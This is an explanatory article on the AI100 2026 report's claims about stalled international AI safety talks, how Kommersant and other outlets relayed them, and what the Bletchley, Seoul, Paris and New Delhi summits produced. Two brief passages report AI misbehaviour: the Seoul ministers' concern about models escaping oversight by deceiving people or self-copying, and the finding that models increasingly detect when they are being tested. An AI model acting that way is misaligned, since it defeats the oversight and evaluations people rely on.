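# The AI100 2026 report on international AI safety talks and US–China cooperation

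## The AI100 study and how its 2026 report was made

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project in which a group of experts assesses every five years how artificial intelligence is advancing and how it affects society. It began in 2014 and has produced reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Most of it is about technology, science and money, but press accounts also picked out two claims about diplomacy: that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, and that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

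### Origins

In an account on the AI100 website, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, traces the project to a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, held in 2008 and 2009. The panel's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a programme lasting a century, which Stanford accepted in 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the launch to December of that year. Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the first chair of the committee that oversees AI100, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel that wrote the 2016 report.

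Stone discussed that first report with Juha Sipilä, then prime minister of Finland, at Sipilä's invitation, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). The preface to the second report, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), credits the first with influencing discussions on government advisory boards in several countries, though this is the project's own estimate of its influence. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) lists government as one of four audiences for the 2021 edition, along with the general public, industry and AI researchers.

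### The committee and the panel

A standing committee and a study panel produce each report. The committee is permanent, though its members rotate. They come from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields, and the current chair is Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The committee frames the questions, commissions the report and invites someone to chair the panel. The Brown Daily Herald reported in 2021 that the committee and the panel chair then choose the other panelists together. The panel writes the report, and its work ends when the report is published. The committee recruits a new panel five years later. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) handles the administration.

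Coverage of the 2026 report sometimes blurs the distinction between the panel and the standing committee. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes the panel as an international committee and links to the standing committee's page. The difference matters for the claims about diplomacy because the committee only posed the questions, and the panel answered them. The answers are also not Stanford's in any strong sense. Stanford houses the project, but the committee's chair works in Toronto and the panel's chair in Oxford.

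Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, chairs the 12-person panel. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) names three other members: Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney; and Sara Hooker, who works on machine learning. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three more, all based in Germany. Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt study how computers process language. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studies how people and machines affect each other.

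None of these seven works as a lawyer or international relations scholar, though some have worked on policy questions. Walsh has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, including at the United Nations, and Hooker has written on whether governments should regulate models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Wooldridge specializes in systems of many interacting agents, a field that borrows heavily from game theory, which arms control scholars also use. This background is relevant, but it is not the same as having studied how states negotiate or why they keep or break agreements. Technical researchers would be a majority of the twelve members even if the other five all came from law or diplomacy.

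The 2021 panel had at least one legal scholar, Gillian Hadfield, who is a professor of law and an economist. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* lists Hadfield, then the institute's director, among the members.

In *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*, an interview that the German news service hpd carried on 18 November 2026, Rahwan said that computer scientists built AI but do not necessarily have the concepts and tools to study its social effects in full. Rahwan was arguing for bringing in behavioural scientists, with work, learning, hiring and people's relationships with chatbots in mind, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to diplomacy.

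The interview also gives the best account of how the panel worked. The members were busy researchers in different time zones, and Rahwan called coordination a major challenge. Some of them met during a conference in Singapore, but most of the progress came at an intensive writing workshop that Wooldridge organised at Oxford early in 2026. Other colleagues and the standing committee, which does not write the report, then gave many rounds of comments before publication.

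### What is in the report

The 2026 report is built around 12 standing questions, which the committee puts to every new panel so that readers can compare the answers over time. The 2021 panel answered the first set, whose topics included the most important advances in AI, the prospects for more general intelligence, the most pressing dangers, and how governments should act to ensure responsible development and use.

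AI100 has asked the same questions only since its 2021 report, though it describes its method as returning to them every five years. The 2016 panel instead looked ahead to life in a typical North American city in 2030, domain by domain, covering eight in all, including transport, health care and education. The standing questions came out of the preparation for the second report, when the committee thought hard about setting a pattern that later reports could follow, Stone told The Brown Daily Herald. So far, only the 2021 and 2026 reports can be compared directly.

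The 2021 and 2026 reports also each cover two subjects in more depth. The 2021 subjects came from two workshops that the committee commissioned in 2019 in response to feedback on the first report. One workshop was about AI predictions in high-stakes public decisions, and the other was about AI in the care of people who need physical or emotional help. The 2026 subjects are scaling and the geopolitics of AI. The change suggests that competition between states had become one of the two AI subjects that most needed longer treatment.

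Scaling, the other subject, means building AI systems with ever more data and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, which it calls the "scaling era". It also argues that the approach is running into shortages of both data and compute.

A list of 12 takeaways, most of them a sentence or two long, summarises the report. Smith reprints the list in full. Its topics include scaling, AI's effect on science, the enormous investment in data centres, cybersecurity, military use, fabricated images and recordings, and how little say the public has had. Only two takeaways directly concern relations between states. One is about the small number of American and Chinese organisations that dominate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and the other is about fragmented governance.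 A reader who knows the report only through headlines about Washington and Beijing could easily overestimate how much of it covers relations between states.

### What the earlier panels wrote about governance

The 2016 panel said very little about international governance and proposed no agreements between countries, which is unsurprising given that its assignment was about North American cities. It treated AI policy as a domestic matter. Its members judged that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, since AI is not any one thing and the risks differ greatly from one use to another. They recommended that government at all levels acquire technical expertise, and that public and private funders pay for more research on AI's social effects.

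By 2021 the study had begun to cover international cooperation, and its tone was fairly hopeful. The second panel wrote that more than 60 countries had taken up national AI initiatives in the five years since the first report, and that several significant new multilateral efforts aimed at effective cooperation, but that few countries had moved decisively to regulate AI as such. Two of the best-known multilateral efforts of those years placed no legal obligations on governments: the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020.

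Governments endorse a declaration at a meeting, but it creates no legal duty, whereas a treaty legally binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. Someone who counts declarations as progress will judge the years since 2021 very differently from someone who counts only treaties.

The 2026 panel found little international consensus and was gloomier than the 2021 panel. Cooperation may have got worse in between, or it may simply have failed to deliver what its founders promised. The international summits on AI safety did not begin until 2023, so the 2021 panel could not judge them. It was looking at new initiatives, which tend to look promising before they have results, while the 2026 panel could look at the results themselves.

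### AI100 and the AI Index

Press accounts sometimes confuse AI100 with the AI Index, a different publication from the same institute. The mistake is understandable, because the AI Index started as an idea within AI100, and Walsh sits on both its steering committee and AI100's 2026 panel. Both projects also published in 2026 with twelve takeaways each. HAI introduced that year's index with an article titled *Inside the AI Index: 12 Takeaways from the 2026 Report*.

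Unlike AI100, the AI Index is a yearly compilation of data, which reached its ninth edition in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks, for instance, how quickly generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) reached mass adoption compared with the personal computer and the internet. If a newspaper attributes a number to "Stanford", it more likely comes from the index. The claims about international talks come from AI100 and are not based on measurements by anyone at Stanford.

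### What kind of evidence this is

The AI100 panel read published work and gave its judgement, but gathered no data of its own. The report's figures describe things that others track, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's share of US stock market gains, which the report puts at more than 15% for 2025. The panel also interprets the figures. One interpretation, which Constantin quotes, is that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel bases this on the absence of a visible effect in macroeconomic data and in companies' returns. An economist might disagree with that reading, but could check it against those statistics.

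Expert judgement of this kind is most trustworthy when the experts have first-hand knowledge of the subject. The panel is about as good a source as exists on how language models work and what they could do in early 2026. But the project's record on prediction is mixed, even about AI itself. Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress but did not predict the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mass phenomenon. Wooldridge presented the new report at Stanford on 18 November. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of the talk, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. Since insiders misjudged their own subject, it would be odd to expect this year's panel to be better at predicting how two governments will behave.

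The panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." It did most of its drafting early in 2026 and published in November. The rounds of comments left room for updates, but a report on this schedule will be weakest on the last few months before release, and diplomacy can change a good deal in that time.

The two claims about diplomacy could still be right despite this, but one depends more on the panel's expertise than the other. The claim about whether the talks made progress concerns the past, and the declarations, treaties and accounts of meetings are mostly public. Readers can check it without relying much on the panel's credentials, though they first have to decide what counts as progress. The claim that rules are possible only with both the United States and China is harder to check, because it is about what could happen, it rules out every arrangement that leaves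 out either country, and no published data settles it. Readers have to rely much more on the panel's reasoning, and on whether experts on treaties would accept it.

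## What the panel concluded about the talks, and how the press reported it

In takeaway 11 of the list that Smith reprints, the panel calls AI governance "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security" and sees "little international consensus among states on its direction". This is milder than the headlines. The takeaway does not mention summits, state that talks have failed, or include a condition about the United States and China. Those stronger claims come from a Russian newspaper's summary of a Japanese newspaper's story about the report.

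### The two takeaways on relations between states

"AI governance" includes national laws, technical standards and companies' own policies as well as diplomacy, so someone could fairly call it fragmented even if diplomacy were going well. Only the clause about consensus among states has to be about international relations, and there the panel writes "little", which allows for some. The missing consensus is also about direction, and governments could agree that AI poses serious risks but disagree on whether to respond with treaties, national laws or very little.

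The remark about national security fits two other takeaways, on military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts and on cybersecurity as a major area of risk. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a weapon will probably tell other governments less about its models, and its defence officials will have more say in what it offers at a conference. Takeaway 11 describes these poor conditions for talks but does not predict that the talks will fail. Agreement could still be possible. The United States and the Soviet Union treated nuclear weapons as a matter of national security throughout the Cold War and still signed several treaties limiting them.

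In takeaway 5, the panel finds frontier AI "concentrated among a small number of U.S. and Chinese actors". "Actors" presumably means companies and laboratories more than governments. The panel's concern is who will own the most advanced AI and who will have access to it. This is mostly a problem for other countries, because a country without a frontier developer of its own depends on American or Chinese suppliers. The panel does not mention safety here, but the claim about the two countries depends on this takeaway more than any other. If only American and Chinese organisations build the most capable models, rules that leave out both countries have little effect on how those models are built.

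### From Stanford to Tokyo to Moscow

The Yomiuri, a large Japanese daily, ran a story about the report on 11 November, the day after it came out. The Russian business daily Kommersant posted a three-paragraph summary at 07:52 Moscow time the same day. *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) ("A five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress") credits and links to the Yomiuri.

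The story includes a bracketed note for Russian readers that Russia has designated Stanford an "undesirable organisation". Sharing such an organisation's material can be an offence there, which may be why the story links to a Japanese newspaper instead of the report.

None of the twelve takeaways is about summits or declarations, so the Yomiuri must have used another source, most likely the report's longer discussion of the geopolitics of AI. What the newspapers reported is therefore probably in the report, even though the takeaways leave it out.

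The wording is less reliable. The panel's English text was translated into Japanese and then into Russian, and an English reader of Kommersant needs a third translation. Even the words Kommersant puts in quotation marks may not match the panel's, and some may be the Yomiuri's own summary.

The quotation marks are still informative, because they separate what Kommersant presents as quotation from what it paraphrases. They enclose four phrases:

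- The talks "brought no progress".
- "Summits, treaties and declarations" are appearing in fragmentary form.
- The declarations have "neither legal force nor normative effect".
- The United States and China see AI development as a "contest that they must win".

The story's strongest claim, that rules are possible only if the two countries cooperate, is a paraphrase, not a direct quote. Either newspaper could have added the word "only."

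### The argument, step by step

Kommersant puts the conclusion first and the other claims after it, and it does not spell out how they are connected. Arranged as an argument, they run as follows:

1. Summits, treaties and declarations have appeared piecemeal. Kommersant attributes this to the report, and the panel's word "fragmented" in takeaway 11 supports it.
2. The declarations and closing documents from these meetings have neither legal force nor normative effect. The source is Kommersant alone.
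3. Discussion has moved from safety to the economic benefits of AI. Again the source is Kommersant alone.
4. The United States and China each treat AI as a contest that they must win. Kommersant reports this as a reproach by the panel. Takeaway 11 points the same way with its remark on national security, but names no country.
5. Rules to deal with AI risks are therefore possible only if the United States and China cooperate. The claim is in Kommersant, but the "therefore" is a reconstruction.
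6. The outlook is poor. Kommersant describes the panel as pessimistic that the leading countries will keep to any rules or agreements.

The complaints about piecemeal texts, the lack of legal force and the turn to economics all support the claim that the talks made no progress. They are not evidence of which countries need to cooperate, because they would be just as true if twenty countries were equally to blame.

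The claim about a contest helps to explain why the United States and China are not cooperating, but it does not show that others cannot make rules without them. That conclusion depends on the concentration of frontier AI described in takeaway 5, and on a further assumption that rules on AI risks must bind the organisations that build frontier models and that only their home governments can do this. The assumption is reasonable for dangers that come from how a developer trains or secures a model. It is much weaker for dangers such as fabricated videos, because any country can restrict what people publish within its borders.

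The panel's own forecast also makes it uncertain how long the two countries' lead will last. The panel expects the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to Constantin, who covered the report for the technology site The Next Web. Smaller models and better algorithms could bring developers in other countries closer to the frontier, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would then cover less of the frontier. But giving models more time to reason uses a lot of compute, which favours whoever has the largest data centres.

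The pessimism is also specific. In Kommersant's wording, the doubt is about whether the leading countries would comply with rules, not whether they would agree to any. Diplomacy or pressure is the remedy when a rival refuses to sign an agreement, but if the fear is that it will sign and then cheat, the remedy is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Computer scientists could do more about verification than about diplomacy. This may be reading too much into one sentence, though, since Kommersant could have compressed a broader pessimism into it.

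### What "no progress" can mean

Taken literally, "no progress" contradicts the rest of Kommersant's story, which lists treaties among the developments since 2023. Treaties are binding, and the newspaper's criticism about missing legal force applies only to declarations and closing documents. The panel more likely meant that the talks have produced no rules that constrain frontier AI, or that they haven't brought the main powers closer to agreeing on any. Both readings are consistent with the "little international consensus" in takeaway 11, and both would still be serious failures.

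The Russian adjective translated as "normative" in "normative effect", *normativny*, can also mean "regulatory", as in the ordinary Russian term for a regulatory act. If "regulatory" is meant, the phrase mostly repeats the point that the declarations have no legal force, which is true of any declaration by definition. "Normative" in the sense of social norms would make it a much bolder claim that the declarations have not even changed what governments and companies expect of one another.

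Texts without legal force sometimes change expectations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not a treaty, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc cited its human rights provisions against their own governments for years. Evidence can settle whether any AI declaration has had a similar effect, so the bolder reading is the one worth testing.

The shift from safety to economic benefits also affects how to read the verdict. If governments stopped trying to agree on safety rules and talked about investment instead, the lack of rules is weak evidence about what they could achieve if they tried, and better evidence about what they want. People who hope for rules may find it more discouraging that governments don't want them than that they can't agree on them, but this does not show that agreement is out of reach.

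### Three years of talks, not five

Kommersant's headline mistakenly applies a "five-year cycle" to the talks. Five years is the interval between AI100 reports. The article describes the report as the first in five years and dates the talks from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, three years before the report came out.

Three years is not long for a negotiation on arms or dangerous technology. Talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva in the autumn of 1958. Three years later there was no treaty, and the Soviet Union had just resumed testing. A partial ban followed in 1963, even though a journalist could reasonably have reported "no progress" in late 1961.

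The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI is changing faster than nuclear weapons did around 1960. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented in takeaway 12. A delay that was tolerable for a test ban could leave AI rules out of date before anyone signs them. Still, three years without agreement is weaker evidence that agreement is impossible than five years would be, and readers who see only the headline will get this wrong.

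### How strong the "only if" claim is

Two months before the panel published, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), a wire story of 17 September, described hopes for any kind of global approach to AI safety as depending on the two countries. The panel had done most of its drafting by then, so it probably did not get the idea from this story. More likely, both reflect a view that was already common among people who follow the subject. The panel's agreement is therefore weaker evidence, because it may not be an independent finding.

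The wire story's version is also easier to defend. An approach that left out the two countries with most of the frontier developers would hardly be global, so the statement is close to true by definition. Kommersant's version is about rules to deal with AI risks and omits the word "global". It is false if it means any such rules, because the European Union has a law on AI that needed neither Washington's consent nor Beijing's. Several panel members work in Europe, so the panel can hardly have overlooked this. It more likely meant international rules that would restrain frontier developers in both countries. That claim is plausible but still open to argument.

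Even then, cooperation between the two countries would be necessary but not sufficient, and Kommersant does not report the panel as claiming that it would be enough. Washington and Beijing could agree on rules and then fail to enforce them on their own companies, or developers could move to countries outside the agreement. Readers are more likely to miss this in shorter summaries of the report and conclude that a deal would solve the problem.

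### What the other coverage was about

The Yomiuri and Kommersant centred their stories on the US–China point. Coverage from Stanford, the technology press and Germany mostly led with something else.

Constantin led with economics. The headline and summary are about the limits of scaling, investment that has not paid off and the public's lack of a say. The article also links the panel's remarks on the backlash against data centres to the US midterm elections a week earlier, when voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

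The English press release did not emphasize the diplomatic claims either. In the version Winter published for the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for machine learning research, the line under the headline is about faster scientific discovery, disrupted industries and calls for public input. The release lists international governance last among the report's topics.

Stanford HAI ran an article about the report, "The World Has Changed" by Shana Lynch, and introduced it by saying that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance". This suggests that rules are missing because the technology moves too fast, a problem governments could reduce with quicker procedures and more technical staff. Faster procedures would not help much if the rules are missing because two powers are each trying to win. Both explanations could be partly right, but the newspapers in Tokyo and Moscow relayed only the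 one about rivalry.

On 18 November, the day of Wooldridge's seminar at Stanford, the Financial Times published an article by the panel, which Stanford HAI lists on its page for the seminar. The article was about "handoverism", a term that suggests a worry about handing decisions over to AI systems and does not come from diplomacy or arms control. The article had a large international readership, and the panel seems to have used it to raise a different concern from the one in Kommersant's headline.

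Coverage in Germany focused on the local authors and on Europe. The headline of idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a release with the University of Bonn's logo, is about how AI has developed, spread and changed society. The interview with the panelist Iyad Rahwan, first published as Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, comes closer to geopolitics, since its introduction mentions the growing concentration of AI power. But when asked for the one message that policymakers, researchers and the public should take from the report, Rahwan answered that AI had become a formative force and would bring major change to human culture and institutions. In the German text that hpd carried, his answer does not mention states or treaties.

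The same introduction previews Rahwan's view on why Europe must use its "Sputnik moment". The phrase comes from the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space. It implies a race, and according to Kommersant the panel criticizes Washington and Beijing for treating AI as one. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because Europe could invest to depend less on others without aiming to beat them. But Washington and Beijing could describe their own spending the same way.

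The public event in Bonn on 19 November addressed the same concern. Winter (2026), in *AI-Revolution*, reports that the discussion covered technological independence, responsibility towards society and the resources needed to develop and run AI. The conclusion in the headline is that Europe needs infrastructure and clear rules.

This starts from the same fact as the claim in Kommersant, that frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, but leads to different advice. One response is to press the two countries to cooperate, and the other is to build up a third centre of AI development with its own rules. If Europe succeeded in becoming that centre, it would have more influence over any agreement, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover less of frontier AI. There would also be one more party that has to agree.

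## What the AI summits produced, 2023 to 2026

Governments have held four AI summits, and each ended with at least one declaration. The first was in Britain, and Kommersant dates the start of the talks to it.

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | Yes | Yes |
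| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes |

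The United States and China both endorsed the first summit text, in 2023, and the latest, in 2026, but each stayed out of at least one in between. Their endorsement of the 2026 declaration does not show that they reconciled, because the text contains so little that rivals could sign it without settling any of their disagreements.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The resulting agreement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is mostly about danger. The governments wrote that the most capable models pose particular risks, through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them, and that they were most worried about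 cybersecurity and biotechnology. It is still the only summit text in which the United States and China together acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm.

The governments at Bletchley set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would make its own. They also accepted that their approaches might differ. Bletchley was the most safety-minded of the four summits, but even there nobody promised common rules, so it is a little unfair to blame it for not producing them.

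At the summit, the United States and Britain both announced government institutes for AI safety, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit also launched an international panel of experts to advise on a report about the science of frontier AI.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit six months later and dropped "safety" from the name. The leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and in an annex they stated their intent to link their new institutes in an international network. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the texts.

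China signed nothing in Seoul. It had no chance to sign the leaders' texts because the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley, according to CSIS. The Independent reported that China took part in the ministers' talks in Seoul, but it did not sign their statement.

That statement has more substance than anything else in the series. The ministers named two kinds of severe risk: models that help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also took up the idea of thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model becomes severely dangerous unless its developer takes precautions. Any rule for frontier AI needs such a threshold so that regulators know which models the rule covers.

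The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The Independent overstated this when it wrote that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. The title of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* is more accurate, since the ministers promised more work.

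### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-host, wanted a summit about AI in the public interest. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories of the summit statement list six priorities, including wider access to AI, better jobs, sustainability and less concentrated markets. Some signatories launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

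The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but their statement does not mention the thresholds. The word "risks" occurs only once, in a sentence about information integrity.

China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. JD Vance, the US vice-president, complained in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety". The British prime minister's office said it could not agree on all parts of the text, The Wire reported. A British spokesperson also objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States therefore refused because it disliked talk of restraint, while Britain, at least by its own account, wanted more on security.

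### New Delhi, February 2026

India, the first host from the Global South, aimed to spread AI's benefits to developing countries and admitted some 300,000 people to its summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who attended, calls the result "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The investment figures support that description. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion in the headline. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an advisory firm's analysis, attributes $110 billion in pledges to the Indian conglomerate Reliance and $100 billion to its rival Adani.

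The declaration, published in full in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers seven themes, including workers' skills and energy efficiency. Most of the initiatives under them are charters, playbooks or online platforms. The signatories generally "take note" of these or "recognize" them, which in diplomatic language is much weaker than promising to act. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

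This helps to explain why Washington signed. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings suggests that the US signature may still show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but a government gives up little by signing a text that creates no obligations and no new body. China also signed, although DGA Group noted that few Chinese participants attended.

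### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 and said AI governance must become operational, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government has since chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the two priorities as AI that drives innovation and social progress, and AI that people develop and use responsibly.

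That would bring safety partway back onto the agenda, at least on paper. The United Arab Emirates is due to host after Switzerland. But the gaps between summits have grown each time, from about six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. Summits this far apart are a poor way to keep up with AI, whatever is on the agenda.

### Did attention move from safety to economic benefit?

The summits' names alone lend some support to the shift from safety to economics that Kommersant reported, since a "Safety" summit gave way to an "Action" summit and then an "Impact" summit. The declarations are better evidence. Both the first and the latest contain a sentence about AI's potential:

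| Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development" |

The Bletchley declaration uses the word "risk" or "risks" more than 15 times. The New Delhi text doesn't use either word, and it doesn't use "safety" or "frontier". One of its seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI", but that section mostly endorses voluntary industry measures and frameworks that "enable innovation". DGA Group reports that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events in Delhi but hardly at all in the public discussions among political and business leaders. The pledges AI companies made there were about data on jobs and testing models in more languages.

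The claim is right about the summits, with two qualifications. Bletchley also covered AI's benefits. Its declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and calls for rules that favour innovation. The shift also began before the second Trump administration, which some people blame for it. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the US government still strongly supported AI safety institutes, the Seoul leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

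The topics that replaced safety were also broader than "economic benefit". The Paris signatories wrote about human rights, gender equality and the environment as well as growth. By the New Delhi summit, human rights had disappeared too, and the remaining topics mostly concerned access: who gets to use AI, in which languages, and on whose computers.

There is a serious argument that this was a correction. Singh (2026), who works on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the Delhi summit established the spread of AI and development as legitimate aims of global cooperation, rather than things to deal with after safety. Many governments seem to agree. The organisers of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026)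 reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The guest list grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 87 at New Delhi. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer, and for them being left out is a more immediate danger than a model that escapes control. It is hard to invite everyone and still concentrate on frontier risk in a two-page statement that all of them will sign.

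### How a summit text is made

The host writes a draft and circulates it to other governments before the summit. A revised New Delhi draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), reached EU member states on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It matches the final text except for the list of signatories and a few grammar corrections. The Paris statement was also circulated in advance. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before that summit opened, describes the text as ready "to be adopted". Officials had done the bargaining beforehand, and at least in New Delhi, the leaders can have changed very little.

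Governments do not vote on the summit declarations. A government that dislikes a phrase can threaten not to sign, and the threat is more effective from a large state because a declaration on AI without the United States or China looks like a failure. DGA Group gives two examples from New Delhi. A proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The final text also omits "inclusivity", although it was a central theme of the speech by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. DGA Group attributes such changes to outside pressure but does not name a country. The most likely source is the United States, which refused to sign a Paris statement with "Inclusive" in its title, but this is a guess.

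France kept the wording of its declaration even though that meant losing a signature. India put signatures first. Its technology minister had said that at least 70 signatories were expected, according to TIME, and the government then delayed the declaration to "maximise" the number. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed when the declaration came out. The EU endorsed it but reportedly withheld support from some initiatives that it thought duplicated work at the UN.

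None of the four declarations assigns anyone to check whether governments do what they said they would. The series has no permanent secretariat, and each new host brings its own priorities. The closest thing to a check was at Seoul, where the hosts were to ask "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

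The Seoul thresholds show how work was lost between summits. Ministers from 27 countries wanted proposals ready for Paris. By then France had its own agenda, the United States had a new government, and no official was responsible for following up on the proposals. The Paris signatories wrote about other subjects, without reporting that the work had failed or been postponed.

### The International AI Safety Report

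The expert report started at Bletchley has proved more durable than any of the declarations. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in an interim version for Seoul, in full in January 2025, and in a second edition in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal research institute, provide the secretariat.

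A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists read the early chapters, and a full draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the text. Governments can therefore criticise a finding through their nominees but cannot remove it, as they could in a declaration. They have more control over the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. Officials may feel less bound by a report they did not approve, but it is also less likely to be watered down.

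The 2026 edition names 29 countries whose nominees sit on the advisory panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The list has China but not the United States, though it is introduced with "including" and may be incomplete. Company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer. Two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

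Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They write that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They also found that testing before release had become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to support but leaves those governments to decide what to do.

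### The network of institutes

The second summit outcome still in place is the network that leaders proposed in Seoul. It began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its membership was unchanged in the summer of 2026. China has never been a member. The network grew out of the leaders' session, to which the Seoul hosts had not invited China, so China's absence dates from the network's design and is not evidence that Beijing turned down an offer.

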